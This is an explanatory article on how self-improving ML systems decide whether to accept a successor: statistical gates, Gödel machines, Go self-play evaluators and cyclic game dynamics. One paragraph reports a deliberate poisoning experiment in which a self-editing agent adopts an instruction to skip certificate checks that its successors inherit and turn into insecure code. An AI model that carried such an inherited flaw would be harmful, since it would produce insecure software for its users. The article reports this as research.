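# How self-improving machine-learning systems decide whether to accept a successor model

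## What accepting a successor means

A self-improving machine-learning system produces changed versions of itself and uses some of them for further development. It may change a neural network's numerical weights, a language model's instructions, or the code that lets the model run commands and edit files. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes in its history of self-improving systems Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and removed the bad rules by hand.

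Current systems run with far less supervision, so a written rule makes most of the rejections. This rule, called the acceptance gate, determines whether a changed version replaces the one in use. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of which self-modifications to accept "a central challenge".

### One round of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to do programming tasks, that tends to submit patches without testing them. Adding invented scores makes this a worked example.

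The incumbent, the version now in use, solves 60 of 100 programming tasks. A proposer, here the agent itself, reads the logs of its failures and makes a change, adding an instruction to run the tests before submitting. The agent with the new instruction is the candidate. An evaluator, here an automatic checker and another 100 tasks of the same kind, scores the candidate at 64. The gate compares 64 with 60. If it accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the successor, and the next round starts from the successor's failures and instructions. If it rejects the candidate, the incumbent stays and the proposer tries something else.

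Accepting a successor differs from choosing the best of ten trained models by validation score, although both involve comparing numbers. The ten models already exist, so an engineer who picks the second best loses only the difference between the two, once. In a self-improving system, the accepted version writes the next edits or generates the next training data, so a mistake affects how later versions are produced.

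Pu and colleagues report an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave a self-editing agent benchmark tasks whose websites used self-signed security certificates. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The poisoning was deliberate, so the experiment does not measure how often such flaws arise by accident, but it shows that later rounds of selection can fail to remove them. A wrong rejection also has lasting effects, though they are less visible, because the system loses every version that would have descended from the rejected candidate.

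### From no gate to a proof

The loosest rule is to always accept the latest version. Ordinary neural-network training does this after each small weight update, but the rule can fail when the changes are larger. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a self-editing agent for 100 rounds, with each new version automatically replacing the last. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median test score over five runs was 0.0. The first version had also scored 0.0, because it could not produce answers in the required format. The same system reached 0.71 when it could branch from a store of all its earlier versions. Scores varied widely among the runs without the store, and the comparison does not show how well a simple gate would have worked in place of the store.

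A greedy gate accepts any candidate whose measured score exceeds the incumbent's, so a new instruction that scores 64 replaces one that scores 60. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this as the near-universal rule among agents that edit themselves. A fixed-margin gate requires a set amount of improvement, such as a gain of 5 points or, for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, a 55% win rate. With a 5-point margin, the new instruction would be rejected because it gained only 4. A statistical test accepts a candidate only if chance alone would rarely produce its measured gain, so the gain required depends on how much testing was done.

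An archive, which stores many past versions that new ones may branch from, doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it doesn't need a single winner. The 60-task and the 64-task agent can both stay, as in the archive of coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Admission can then be lenient, because the system can be strict later, when it chooses which stored version to build on. At the far end of the scale, a candidate replaces the incumbent only after a formal mathematical proof that the replacement is an improvement.

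### How much a measured score is worth

Every gate that does not require a proof relies on a measurement, which has to come from held-out data, test material that neither the proposer nor the candidate has seen. If the agent had written its new instruction after reading its failures on the tasks the gate uses, a score of 64 might mean only that it had fixed those particular failures. A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each acceptance or rejection reveals a little about what scores well on it. ZayxShawn's experiments therefore use 40 problems for the gate's decisions in every round and keep 120 fresh ones hidden from the gate to check afterwards whether those decisions were right.

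A measured gain can also be due to chance. If a version solves a share *p* of all possible tasks of some kind, its score on a random sample of *n* tasks will vary around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a version that solves 60% of tasks, the standard error on a sample of 100 is 4.9 percentage points, and roughly two-thirds of samples give a score within one standard error of the true rate. The gain is the difference between two scores, so it varies more than either one. When the two versions are tested on separate samples of 100 tasks, its standard error is about 7 points, which is larger than the 4-point gain measured in the worked case.

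Running both versions on the same 100 tasks makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can get an easier set by luck. Suppose the candidate solves 10 tasks that the incumbent failed and fails 6 that the incumbent solved. The standard error of the 4-point gain drops to about 4 points, which is still as large as the gain. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

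In games, researchers usually measure a win rate and convert it to the Elo scale from chess. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. A 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 Elo points, 64% to about 100 and 76% to about 200. The conversion makes it easy to add up gains over many generations, provided that a single number can describe a player's strength, but it does not reduce sampling noise. If a candidate wins 55 of 100 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 points weaker than the incumbent to about 106 points stronger.

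### Two ways to be wrong

A gate commits a false acceptance when it accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, and a false rejection when it rejects one that is better. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate sound if it never commits a false acceptance and complete if it never commits a false rejection. They point out that either property alone is trivial, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

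The gates in between reduce one error but increase the other. The table gives approximate rates for an incumbent that truly solves 60% of tasks, with each version tested on its own fresh sample. The middle column assumes the candidate is as good as the incumbent, and the right-hand column assumes it is truly 5 points better.

| Gate | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% |
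| Any measured gain (greedy), 100 tasks | 47% | 26% |
| Gain of at least 5 points, 100 tasks | 26% | 47% |
| Gain of at least 12 points, 100 tasks | 5% | 83% |
| Gain of at least 3 points, 1,600 tasks | 4% | 12% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% |

Moving the threshold on the 100-task test reduces the errors in one column but increases those in the other, and only the larger test reduces both.

The rates also understate the problem when good proposals are rare. Suppose one proposal in 20 is truly 5 points better and the other 19 change nothing. Then about 92% of the greedy gate's acceptances are false. With the 12-point margin, about 84% are still false, because the margin rejects most of the real improvements along with the noise.

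ZayxShawn compared a greedy gate with a stricter statistical gate on a small language model solving school arithmetic problems, where one available edit raised accuracy by about 18 points. The greedy gate gained the full 18 points, but 17% of the changes it accepted lowered accuracy on fresh problems. The stricter gate accepted no such changes and gained 14 points. Which gate is preferable depends on the length of the run. The greedy gate gained more over a short run, but over a long one, later edits build on each harmful change.

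### The Gödel machine

Demanding proof is a way to rule out false acceptance altogether, at least relative to the assumptions of the proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out what such a system would look like. It is a program with two parts. One part acts in the world and collects reward, and the other searches for proofs about the program itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever is known about the environment, the program's own initial code, and a utility function *u*, typically the total reward to expect over the rest of the machine's life. It generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and an attempted proof. The machine hands over control only when a proof ends in a theorem of this form:

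*u*(switch to the replacement now) > *u*(keep running the current program)

This condition is harder to meet than it looks because keeping the current program, the option on the right-hand side, means continuing to search. Its utility therefore already counts every better replacement the search might find later, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. The proof also covers the consequences of the switch, including any rewrites the new program later makes. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine accepts a rewrite once it has proved that the rewrite will not make things worse.

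A Gödel machine rejects some real improvements because it cannot prove that they are improvements. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and these can include statements that a change is an improvement. Other proofs exist but do not fit in the machine's time and memory. Moser and colleagues show that, for programs in general, a proof-based test misses infinitely many real improvements. Schmidhuber responds to such objections that a machine with a finite life faces a finite number of events, and that some useful theorems are easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is plainly worth the moment it takes to install the faster code.

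That answer is fair for speed-ups, where the new code computes the same thing in less time, but not for the coding agent. Whether the instruction "run the tests first" helps depends on how a very large neural network responds to a sentence, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. Extra tools ought to help a coding agent, but a testing tool tuned for one setup may hinder it in another. They conclude that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. A better theorem prover would not remove this obstacle, because there is no precise description of the system to prove things about.

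Schmidhuber's earlier, more modest success-story algorithm accepts self-modifications first and later undoes any that were not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Because the check comes later, the evidence for a change includes its effect on the changes that came after it.

Even a more sophisticated automatic gate cannot, in general, avoid both accepting bad successors and rejecting good ones. Moser and colleagues prove this by constructing a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision gets this candidate wrong. However, the construction needs unlimited running time. If each test has a time limit and the number of candidates is capped, as in every real system, a gate can run all the candidates and determine their time-limited scores exactly.

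A gate can be right about that score and still accept successors that can solve fewer tasks. In another of their constructions, a program solves 100 tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one of the slow solutions fast enough and breaks another. The score rises by one each round, so the gate correctly accepts every update. After 50 rounds, the score has risen from 0 to 50 without any candidate cheating, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have exposed the loss.

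### Three claims that one score cannot support

When a gate accepts the 64-task agent, saying that the system has improved itself involves three separate claims, according to Pu and colleagues. Each needs its own evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the candidate does the intended job better than the incumbent under stated test conditions. A candidate can be better in this sense because it finds solutions in fewer attempts, even if it can't solve any new problems. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two search procedures for repairing small logic programs. One tried repairs blindly and needed 1,094 checks on average to find a correct one, while the other learned from its failed attempts and needed about 10. With a limit of, say, 50 checks, the second would look far more capable, and for many purposes it would be, but given enough checks both could solve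 exactly the same 2,187 problems.

A broader claim is that the gain persists in the successor. To support it, Pu and colleagues require evidence that later versions inherit the change, use it, and still show the gain when retested. An agent can inherit an instruction to run the tests but stop following it because the file containing it has grown too long. The score of 64 was measured at acceptance, so detecting this failure requires rerunning the old tasks on later versions.

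The most ambitious claim is that the successor is better at producing further improvements. For coding agents, this may follow from getting better at coding, since editing their own code is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues note in *Hyperagents* that this argument depends on the overlap between the two tasks, and that there is no particular reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poetry to get better at modifying its own code. Even for coding agents, the link looks weak. Wang and colleagues compared the benchmark-based scores that guided two earlier self-editing systems with how well each agent's descendants eventually did, and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A score that pooled the results of an agent's descendants had a correlation of 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

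The *Hyperagents* experiments also directly test the ability to improve agents. Zhang and colleagues freeze the component that writes the edits, let it produce up to 50 new versions of a basic agent, and record how much the best one outperforms the original. When the task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the initial editing component achieved a median gain of zero. Components from agents that had already become much better at other tasks under a fixed improvement procedure achieved a median gain near zero. Components from agents that could rewrite that procedure achieved large gains.

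Freezing the component matters because a proposer will also find better candidates if it simply gets more attempts. Pu and colleagues therefore call for comparing the old and new improvement procedures from the same starting point and with the same total budget. Few studies make this comparison. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has yet shown that improvement reliably accelerates.

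## Match tests between the new and the current player in self-play

Two-player games provide unusually clear evidence of whether a new version is better than the current one, because the rules determine who won and a program can play its earlier versions as many times as the hardware allows. From 2017 on, several teams trained programs to play the board game Go by self-play, in which a system generates its training data by playing against itself. The teams disagreed about whether a new version should have to win a match before it replaces the current one.

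### AlphaGo Zero's evaluator

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned without human games. Its neural network picks out promising moves in a position and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to examine many possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

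Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe training, evaluation and self-play as separate processes that run in parallel. A candidate passes through them like this:

1. The trainer updates the network on positions from the latest 500,000 self-play games. Every 1,000 training steps it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, which becomes the candidate.
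2. The evaluator plays 400 games between the candidate and the incumbent. Both run 1,600 simulated continuations before each move and play the move that the search explored most, without the randomness that self-play adds to try out unusual moves.
3. If the candidate wins more than 55% of the games, which means at least 221, it replaces the incumbent.
4. The new incumbent generates the next self-play games, 25,000 in each iteration, and is the opponent that later candidates have to beat.
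5. If the candidate falls short, the old incumbent goes on generating games, and the trainer carries on from where it was.

According to Silver and colleagues, the match is meant to ensure that the best available player generates the data. They set the required win rate above 50% to avoid accepting a new player by chance.

This gate controls which network produces data, but it never resets the trainer, so the next checkpoint, 1,000 steps later, retains what a rejected one learned. A false rejection therefore only delays progress, whereas a self-editing agent may lose a rejected edit for good. If each checkpoint is 10 Elo points stronger than the one before, the first has about a 7% chance of passing and the fourth, if the first three fail, has about a 60% chance. On average, the incumbent changes after three or four checkpoints.

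The matches added little computation. The three-day training run took 700,000 steps and produced 4.9 million self-play games. Testing all 700 checkpoints would take 280,000 games, about 6% as many.

### AlphaZero drops the match

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, had no evaluator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write that it "simply maintains a single neural network that is updated continually". Self-play always uses the latest weights, even if they play worse than the previous ones.

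Their only explanation is that AlphaZero does this "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete". They did not train a second AlphaZero with the evaluator left in. AlphaZero did win 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, but removing the gate was one of many changes. AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large, handled the symmetries of the board differently, and used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games. The match shows that a program without a gate can reach the level of one with a gate, but not whether dropping the gate helped.

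### What the open replications did

DeepMind did not release its code, so other groups rebuilt the system from the published descriptions, and each had to decide whether to use the gate.

Leela Zero, which ran on volunteers' computers, kept the match test. According to SAI (2019), a paper on a related Go project, a new network played 400 games against the current one and had to win at least 55% of them to replace it.

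Facebook's ELF OpenGo at first used a gate, which required a new model to win a match against the current one, but later removed it. Tian reports in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that the first version had 100 graphics processors (GPUs) that played only evaluation games, while between 300 and 2,000 others generated self-play games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that a self-play game took on the order of an hour on their hardware, while the trainer finished a new model every 10 to 15 minutes. In the gated version, every machine abandoned its unfinished games whenever a new model won its match. In the ungated version, the machines loaded the newest weights and continued their games. This made self-play more than five times faster, but meant that one network might start a game and another finish it. The team suspected that such mixed games would do little harm, and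 tests supported this.

ELF OpenGo's main run therefore had no gate, but Tian and colleagues still had to choose a network to release. They compared models from the run in pairs and picked one saved after 1.29 million training steps, although training had continued to 1.5 million. The last network was not the obvious choice, because strength had gone up and down a good deal during the run.

Minigo, a replication that ran on Google's cloud service, also followed AlphaZero. *Results*, the project's log of its training runs, describes a process "with no evaluation of the new models". The developers played matches between networks to follow progress, but did not use the results to choose which network generated data. In one run, they noticed that strength varied a lot from one network to the next, and that the variation seemed to grow as training went on. Minigo still became strong enough to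 play evenly against Leela Zero after ten days of training on 800 TPUs, according to the project's paper, *Minigo*.

KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), kept a gate but made it much easier to pass. A candidate must win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current network, so a tie is enough. The candidate is a weighted average of recent snapshots of the network's weights, with newer ones counting more, which should reduce the variation between single checkpoints. The test games use a modest search of 300 positions per move, later 400. They turn off most of the randomness used in self-play, though the board size and some of the rules still vary between games.

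*Selfplay Training*, KataGo's own instructions, describes the gatekeeper as optional and says the loop "works perfectly fine without it". It recommends the gatekeeper mainly at the start of a run, to check that the setup works and the network is getting stronger.

KataGo's public training run, which volunteers have powered since November 2020, does not require new networks to reach a set score in a match before they generate data. KataGo's *About This Run* says that new networks go up on the site and play rating games against a variety of other KataGo networks. By September 2026 the run had collected 958 networks, 106 million training games and 2.1 million rating games. The maintainers make the bigger changes themselves. In April 2026 they started using a large network that outside contributors had trained, and in August they switched self-play to a new type of network, the transformer.

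### How often each rule errs

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo both use a match of a few hundred games with a pass mark near half, but their rules behave very differently. If the games are independent and there are no draws, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, so under each rule the chance of passing depends only on the candidate's true win rate against the incumbent.

In AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match, a candidate as strong as the current player wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It reaches the required 221 wins, about two standard deviations above the mean, about 2% of the time. A candidate with a true win rate of 55% averages 220 wins, one short of the requirement, so it passes slightly less than half the time. KataGo's match has 200 games and requires 100 wins. An equally strong candidate averages 100 wins in that match, and one with a true win rate of 55%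 averages 110.

| Candidate's true win rate | Passes AlphaGo Zero's rule | Passes KataGo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost never | 0.2% |
| 45% | almost never | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.8% |

KataGo's rule accepts more than half of the candidates that are only as strong as the incumbent, but in self-play this does no damage, because the data stays as good as it was. The rows at 40% and 45% show how well each gate protects against weaker candidates. KataGo's gate stops nearly every candidate at 40% and lets through about one in eleven at 45%, while still accepting most small improvements at once. AlphaGo Zero's gate admits practically no weaker candidates, but it rejects nine out of ten that would win 52% of their games.

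Repeated testing also makes a false acceptance more likely. If training has stalled and every new checkpoint is exactly as strong as the incumbent, AlphaGo Zero's rule has about a 50% chance of accepting at least one of them in 34 attempts.

These figures assume that the games are independent and that the evaluator counts them fairly. Two programs that always play their preferred move may repeat nearly the same game, in which case 400 games provide less information than 400 independent ones. Tian and colleagues warn against starting 1,000 evaluation games on many machines and computing the win rate from the first 400 to finish, because that biases the win rate towards whichever network does better in short games.

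### Stopping a match early

A match of fixed length wastes games once the result is clear. In AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match, a candidate that has lost 180 of its first 300 games can't reach the required 221 wins, so the last 100 games are unnecessary. Stopping as soon as the score looks convincing saves games but raises the error rate, because each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If the tester looks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, a test with a nominal 5% error rate has a real one of about 19%.

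*Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) describes a match that decides whether a challenger replaces the current player. The match ends when a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate lies entirely above or entirely below one half. It also ends, with no replacement, when the interval becomes narrower than 0.1. According to the paper, this procedure does not give exactly 95% confidence but is precise enough for choosing which weights should generate the training games. This is reasonable when a wrong choice does little harm.

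The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a look after every game and still keeps its error rates close to the chosen ones. The tester first fixes two hypotheses, for example that the candidate's true win rate is *p*₀ = 0.50 or that it is *p*₁ = 0.55. After *W* wins and *L* losses, the log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results than the first:

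LLR = *W* · ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + *L* · ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

The match continues for as long as the LLR stays between two bounds:

- accept the candidate when the LLR reaches ln((1 − β)/α)
- reject it when the LLR falls to ln(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the tolerated chance of accepting a candidate whose true rate is *p*₀, and β is the tolerated chance of rejecting one whose true rate is *p*₁. With both at 5%, the bounds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94, so the match stops when the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

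With win rates of 0.50 and 0.55, each win adds 0.0953 to the LLR and each loss subtracts 0.1054. A candidate that has won 60 of its first 100 games has a total of 60 × 0.0953 − 40 × 0.1054 = 1.50, so the match continues. If it keeps winning at that rate, the total passes 2.94 just before the 200th game and the gate accepts it. A candidate with 110 wins after 200 games has a total of 1.00 and must keep playing. With 90 wins, the total would be −3.01 and the match would have ended in rejection by then.

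By Wald's approximation, this test needs about 530 games on average when either hypothesis is exactly true, while a fixed-length match needs about 1,080 for the same error rates. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match has a higher risk of false rejection. A sequential test with the same error rates as that match, about 2% for false acceptance and 52% for false rejection, would average around 110 games for an equally strong candidate and 240 for one that wins 55% of games. A single match can still run long, especially when the true win rate lies between the two hypotheses, so a practical system also needs a limit on the number of games. Small gains also often fail the test with 5% error rates, which rejects a candidate that truly wins 52% of games about two times in three.

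Leela Zero used the sequential test to end its promotion matches early. Fishtest, the volunteer network that tests changes to the chess engine Stockfish, uses it on a far larger scale. Its candidates, however, are mostly code changes submitted by people, and a useful change may be worth only one or two Elo points. If every game had a winner, distinguishing a gain of 2 Elo from no gain with a 5% error rate in each direction would take about 160,000 games on average. Chess engines draw often, and Fishtest plays each opening twice with the colours reversed. Both reduce the noise, so real tests need fewer games, but still a great many. A change normally has to pass one test with fast games and then another with slower ones. If each test lets through 5% of worthless changes, the two together let through about 1 in 400.

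This much testing is justified in Stockfish because an accepted change stays in the code and later changes build on it. In AlphaGo Zero, a wrongly accepted network generates data only until a new candidate beats it.

### Whether the gate is worth having

The main argument for a gate in self-play is that a bad network generates bad games, and training on them may make the next network even worse. The harm depends on how much of the training data one network supplies. AlphaGo Zero generated about 7,000 games per checkpoint and trained on the latest 500,000. Without a gate, a single bad checkpoint would have supplied about 1.4% of those games before the next checkpoint replaced it. Serious damage would therefore take a long series of bad checkpoints.

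Minigo had such a series in its fifth run. Strength rose sharply after the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and then fell almost all the way back. The part of the network that predicts the winner ended up doing worse than chance on games it had not trained on. For their next attempt, the developers went back to network 173 of that run, a strong one from before the stall, and they returned to it again when that attempt also stalled. Both times they rejected the weaker successors by hand, much later than an automatic gate would have.

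It is less clear that AlphaGo Zero's gate would have saved the run. A strong network would have kept generating the games, but the trainer would have continued from its faulty weights, because this kind of gate never resets them. The Minigo developers suspected poorly shuffled data, a badly chosen learning rate and too few new games per network, and a match against the current player corrects none of these. The gate would still have given them an early warning, as one candidate after another failed. This fits the KataGo developers' advice to use the gatekeeper for debugging.

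ELF OpenGo, however, had no gate and still recovered from a decline in strength. In one of the ratings that Tian and colleagues computed, the network lost strength between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps. It later surpassed an earlier model that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The SAI developers also found that training without a gate was robust in experiments on small boards, although strength oscillated.

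The gate offers this protection but also has drawbacks, of which its use of computing power is the smallest. KataGo used 2 of at most 28 GPUs for gating in the run that Wu describes, and 2 of about 46 in its 2019–20 run, according to the project's history. Delay can be a bigger problem, as ELF OpenGo's abandoned games show, but much of that problem came from how the team built its gate. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator ran alongside training and self-play without stopping either.

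A strict gate also makes the training data stale. While candidates fail, the current player keeps adding games at its own level, so the network in training learns from a player it may already have surpassed. The games may also become too uniform. Tian and colleagues found that training became unstable when they continued it at a very low learning rate, and they suspected that the self-play games were coming from nearly identical networks. A gate that rejects every candidate for a long time would have a similar effect, because a single network would produce all the new games.

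The only head-to-head result on record comes from Tian and colleagues, who trained two small networks from scratch for 12 hours, one in the gated AlphaGo Zero mode and one in the ungated AlphaZero mode. The ungated network won their match 100–0. However, the two modes differed in much more than the gate. The gated system kept stopping to synchronise its machines, and the ungated one generated self-play games more than five times as fast. The team attributed the result to this difference in throughput. The score therefore largely reflects how much a slow implementation held back the gated network, and it provides almost no evidence about whether screening out weak networks helps.

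Other experiments also leave the effect of a gate unclear. In *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019) varied the pass mark (50%, 60% or 70%) and the match length (20, 40 or 100 games) for a program that learned Othello on a small board. They trained only once per setting, too few times to separate the effect of a gate from luck, and they tested no setting without a gate. Their default, 60% of 40 games, accepts an equally strong candidate about 13% of the time. Wu removed six of KataGo's techniques one at a time to measure what each contributed, but the gate was not among them.

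No controlled comparison has settled whether match tests produce stronger players. Such a comparison would need two systems with the same hardware, number of self-play games and number of training steps, differing only in whether a candidate that loses its match may generate data. Each system would need several runs, because strength varies so much within a single run. The evidence so far suggests that self-play in Go can reach superhuman strength without a match test, and that a lenient test helps protect against a collapse while adding little computation. Nobody has shown that a threshold as strict as a 55% win rate produces a stronger player in the end.

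Each generation, SAI's developers train ten candidate networks, play a 50-game match between each candidate and the current network, and promote the candidate with the best score, even if it won fewer than half its games. Such short matches are a poor way to find the strongest candidate. If all ten were as strong as the current network, the best score would still average about 61% by luck. The developers accept this because the matches are meant only to keep out very bad networks. They measure the promoted network's strength in separate matches against networks from up to 11 generations back and, every fourth generation, against a panel of 16 others.

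## Cycles and hidden weaknesses that a match against the last version misses

A match against the incumbent compares a candidate with one opponent, and a longer match only makes that comparison more exact. In many games, C can beat B, and B can beat A, without C being better than A.

Suppose B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. A system starts with A and trains B. If it uses AlphaGo Zero's test, a 400-game match with a 55% threshold, B has about a 98% chance of replacing A. C has the same chance of replacing B, and a third candidate that plays like A has the same chance of replacing C. After those three promotions, the system is back where it began. A 60% win rate corresponds to about 70 Elo points, so the promotion matches show a total gain of 211 points after three steps and about 2,110 after thirty. A gain of 211 points implies that the newest version should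 beat the first in 77% of games, but the two play identically, so each wins half.

The win rates are real, so more games would only confirm them. The cycle is a case of non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors. One extra match, between C and A after the second promotion, would have exposed it, because the ratings predict that C wins 69% of those games and it actually wins 40%.

### Exploitability

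A player's exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent that suits it least. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as how much the best possible opponent gains beyond the result that perfect play guarantees. In a symmetric game without draws, perfect play guarantees a win rate of one half, so for a player π:

exploitability(π) = max over all opponents π′ of P(π′ beats π) − ½

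If A, B and C are the only possible players, each has an exploitability of 10 percentage points, because each loses 60% of its games to one of the others. A player that picks A, B or C at random before every game has an exploitability of zero, because all three win half their games against it. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium because no opponent can beat it on average.

A match against the incumbent measures only one of the win rates in that maximum. If the candidate wins 60% of the games, the incumbent wins 40%, but another opponent could still win 97% of its games against the candidate. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states, but researchers can train an opponent to beat a particular player. That opponent's win rate is a lower bound on the maximum, so a low one does not show that the player is safe.

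### When cycles matter

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out how much of a game a single rating can describe. They write φ(*v*, *w*) for the advantage of player *v* over player *w*, for example *v*'s win rate minus one half. They prove that every such game is the sum of two parts:

- a transitive part, in which φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*) for some rating *f*
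- a cyclic part, in which every player's advantages over some opponents exactly cancel its disadvantages against others

Suppose B beats A in 65% of games, C beats B in 65%, and C and A each win half of their games against each other. If each version's rating is its average advantage, in percentage points above 50%, over all three versions, itself included, then A is rated −5, B 0 and C +5. The ratings account for only 5 of the 15 points by which B beats A and C beats B. The other 10 points come from the circle in the first example. That circle also gives A a 10-point advantage over C, which cancels C's 10-point lead in the ratings.

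A match against the last version is enough in a purely transitive game, where the choice of opponent doesn't matter, but it is worthless in a purely cyclic one, where the system can beat its predecessor forever without getting any better overall. Most games are somewhere in between, and a finite set of test matches can't establish how cyclic a game is. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Similarly, an old version that looks obsolete may be part of a cycle that includes a version nobody has trained yet.

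Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy share a shape in which height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that cycles are longest among strategies of intermediate skill, and proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses players that spend their early moves sending each other identification numbers, then look up in a shared table whether to win or lose against that opponent. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that training runs into such long cycles.

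In experiments closer to training, the team sampled about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs and simulated a learner that keeps a fixed number of versions. At each step, the learner replaces its oldest version with one that beats the current set on average. With a small set, it cycled in every game of this kind. Above a critical size, it reached the strongest player in almost all experiments. No size was large enough in an artificial game with no transitive part, while a single version was enough in a purely transitive game.

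This explains why self-play in Go could get so far with one opponent, and why it helps to have a strong starting point, which puts the system above the widest part. But an engineer cannot use it to work out how many versions to keep, because the critical size depends on the width of the game, and Czarnecki and colleagues know of no simple way to find that width without searching the whole game.

### Adding old versions to the test

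The most obvious fix is to make the candidate play earlier versions too. C wins 40% of its games against A and 60% against B, an average of 50%, so a 55% gate rejects it. This stops the cycle, but the system keeps B, which still loses to C.

A candidate can also have a good average despite losing badly to one old version. If it wins 60% of its games against each of 19 old versions and 10% against the twentieth, it averages 57.5% and passes. The gate could instead require at least an even score against every opponent, but each extra match adds a chance of rejecting a good candidate through bad luck. If a candidate truly wins 55% of games against each of 20 old versions, it has only about a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 100 out of 200 in all 20 independent matches. The test would also take 4,000 games instead of 200.

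Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, also uses the pool for training. Each new version learns to do as well as possible against an even mixture of all earlier ones. In the 60% circle, the learner starts with A and adds B twice, then C, and the shares of the three strategies approach one third each. In two-player games where one side's win is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee applies only to the mixture, so the newest version may still be easy to beat on its own.

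Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, generalise this. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. Play every stored version against every other and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Compute from the table how much weight each stored version should get as an opponent, for example its share in the Nash equilibrium.
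3. Train a new version to beat that weighted mixture.
4. Add it to the store, play the matches that fill in its row of the table, and repeat.

With A and B in the store, the equilibrium puts all its weight on B, and training against B produces C. A gate that replaces the incumbent would keep only one of B and C, but PSRO keeps both, even though C loses to A. The equilibrium then gives each of the three versions a third of the weight, and the loop stops because no version can win more than half its games against that mix. If all the weight went to the newest version instead, PSRO would be the same as training against the last opponent. The loop can stop too early if the training in the third step fails to find a counter-strategy, because that strategy never enters the table.

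Balduzzi and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the stored versions as training opponents, using two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources. Equilibrium weights greatly outperformed self-play but did about as well as equal weights on all stored versions. A variant of equilibrium weighting outperformed both by training each version mainly against opponents it already beat, which kept the stored versions diverse.

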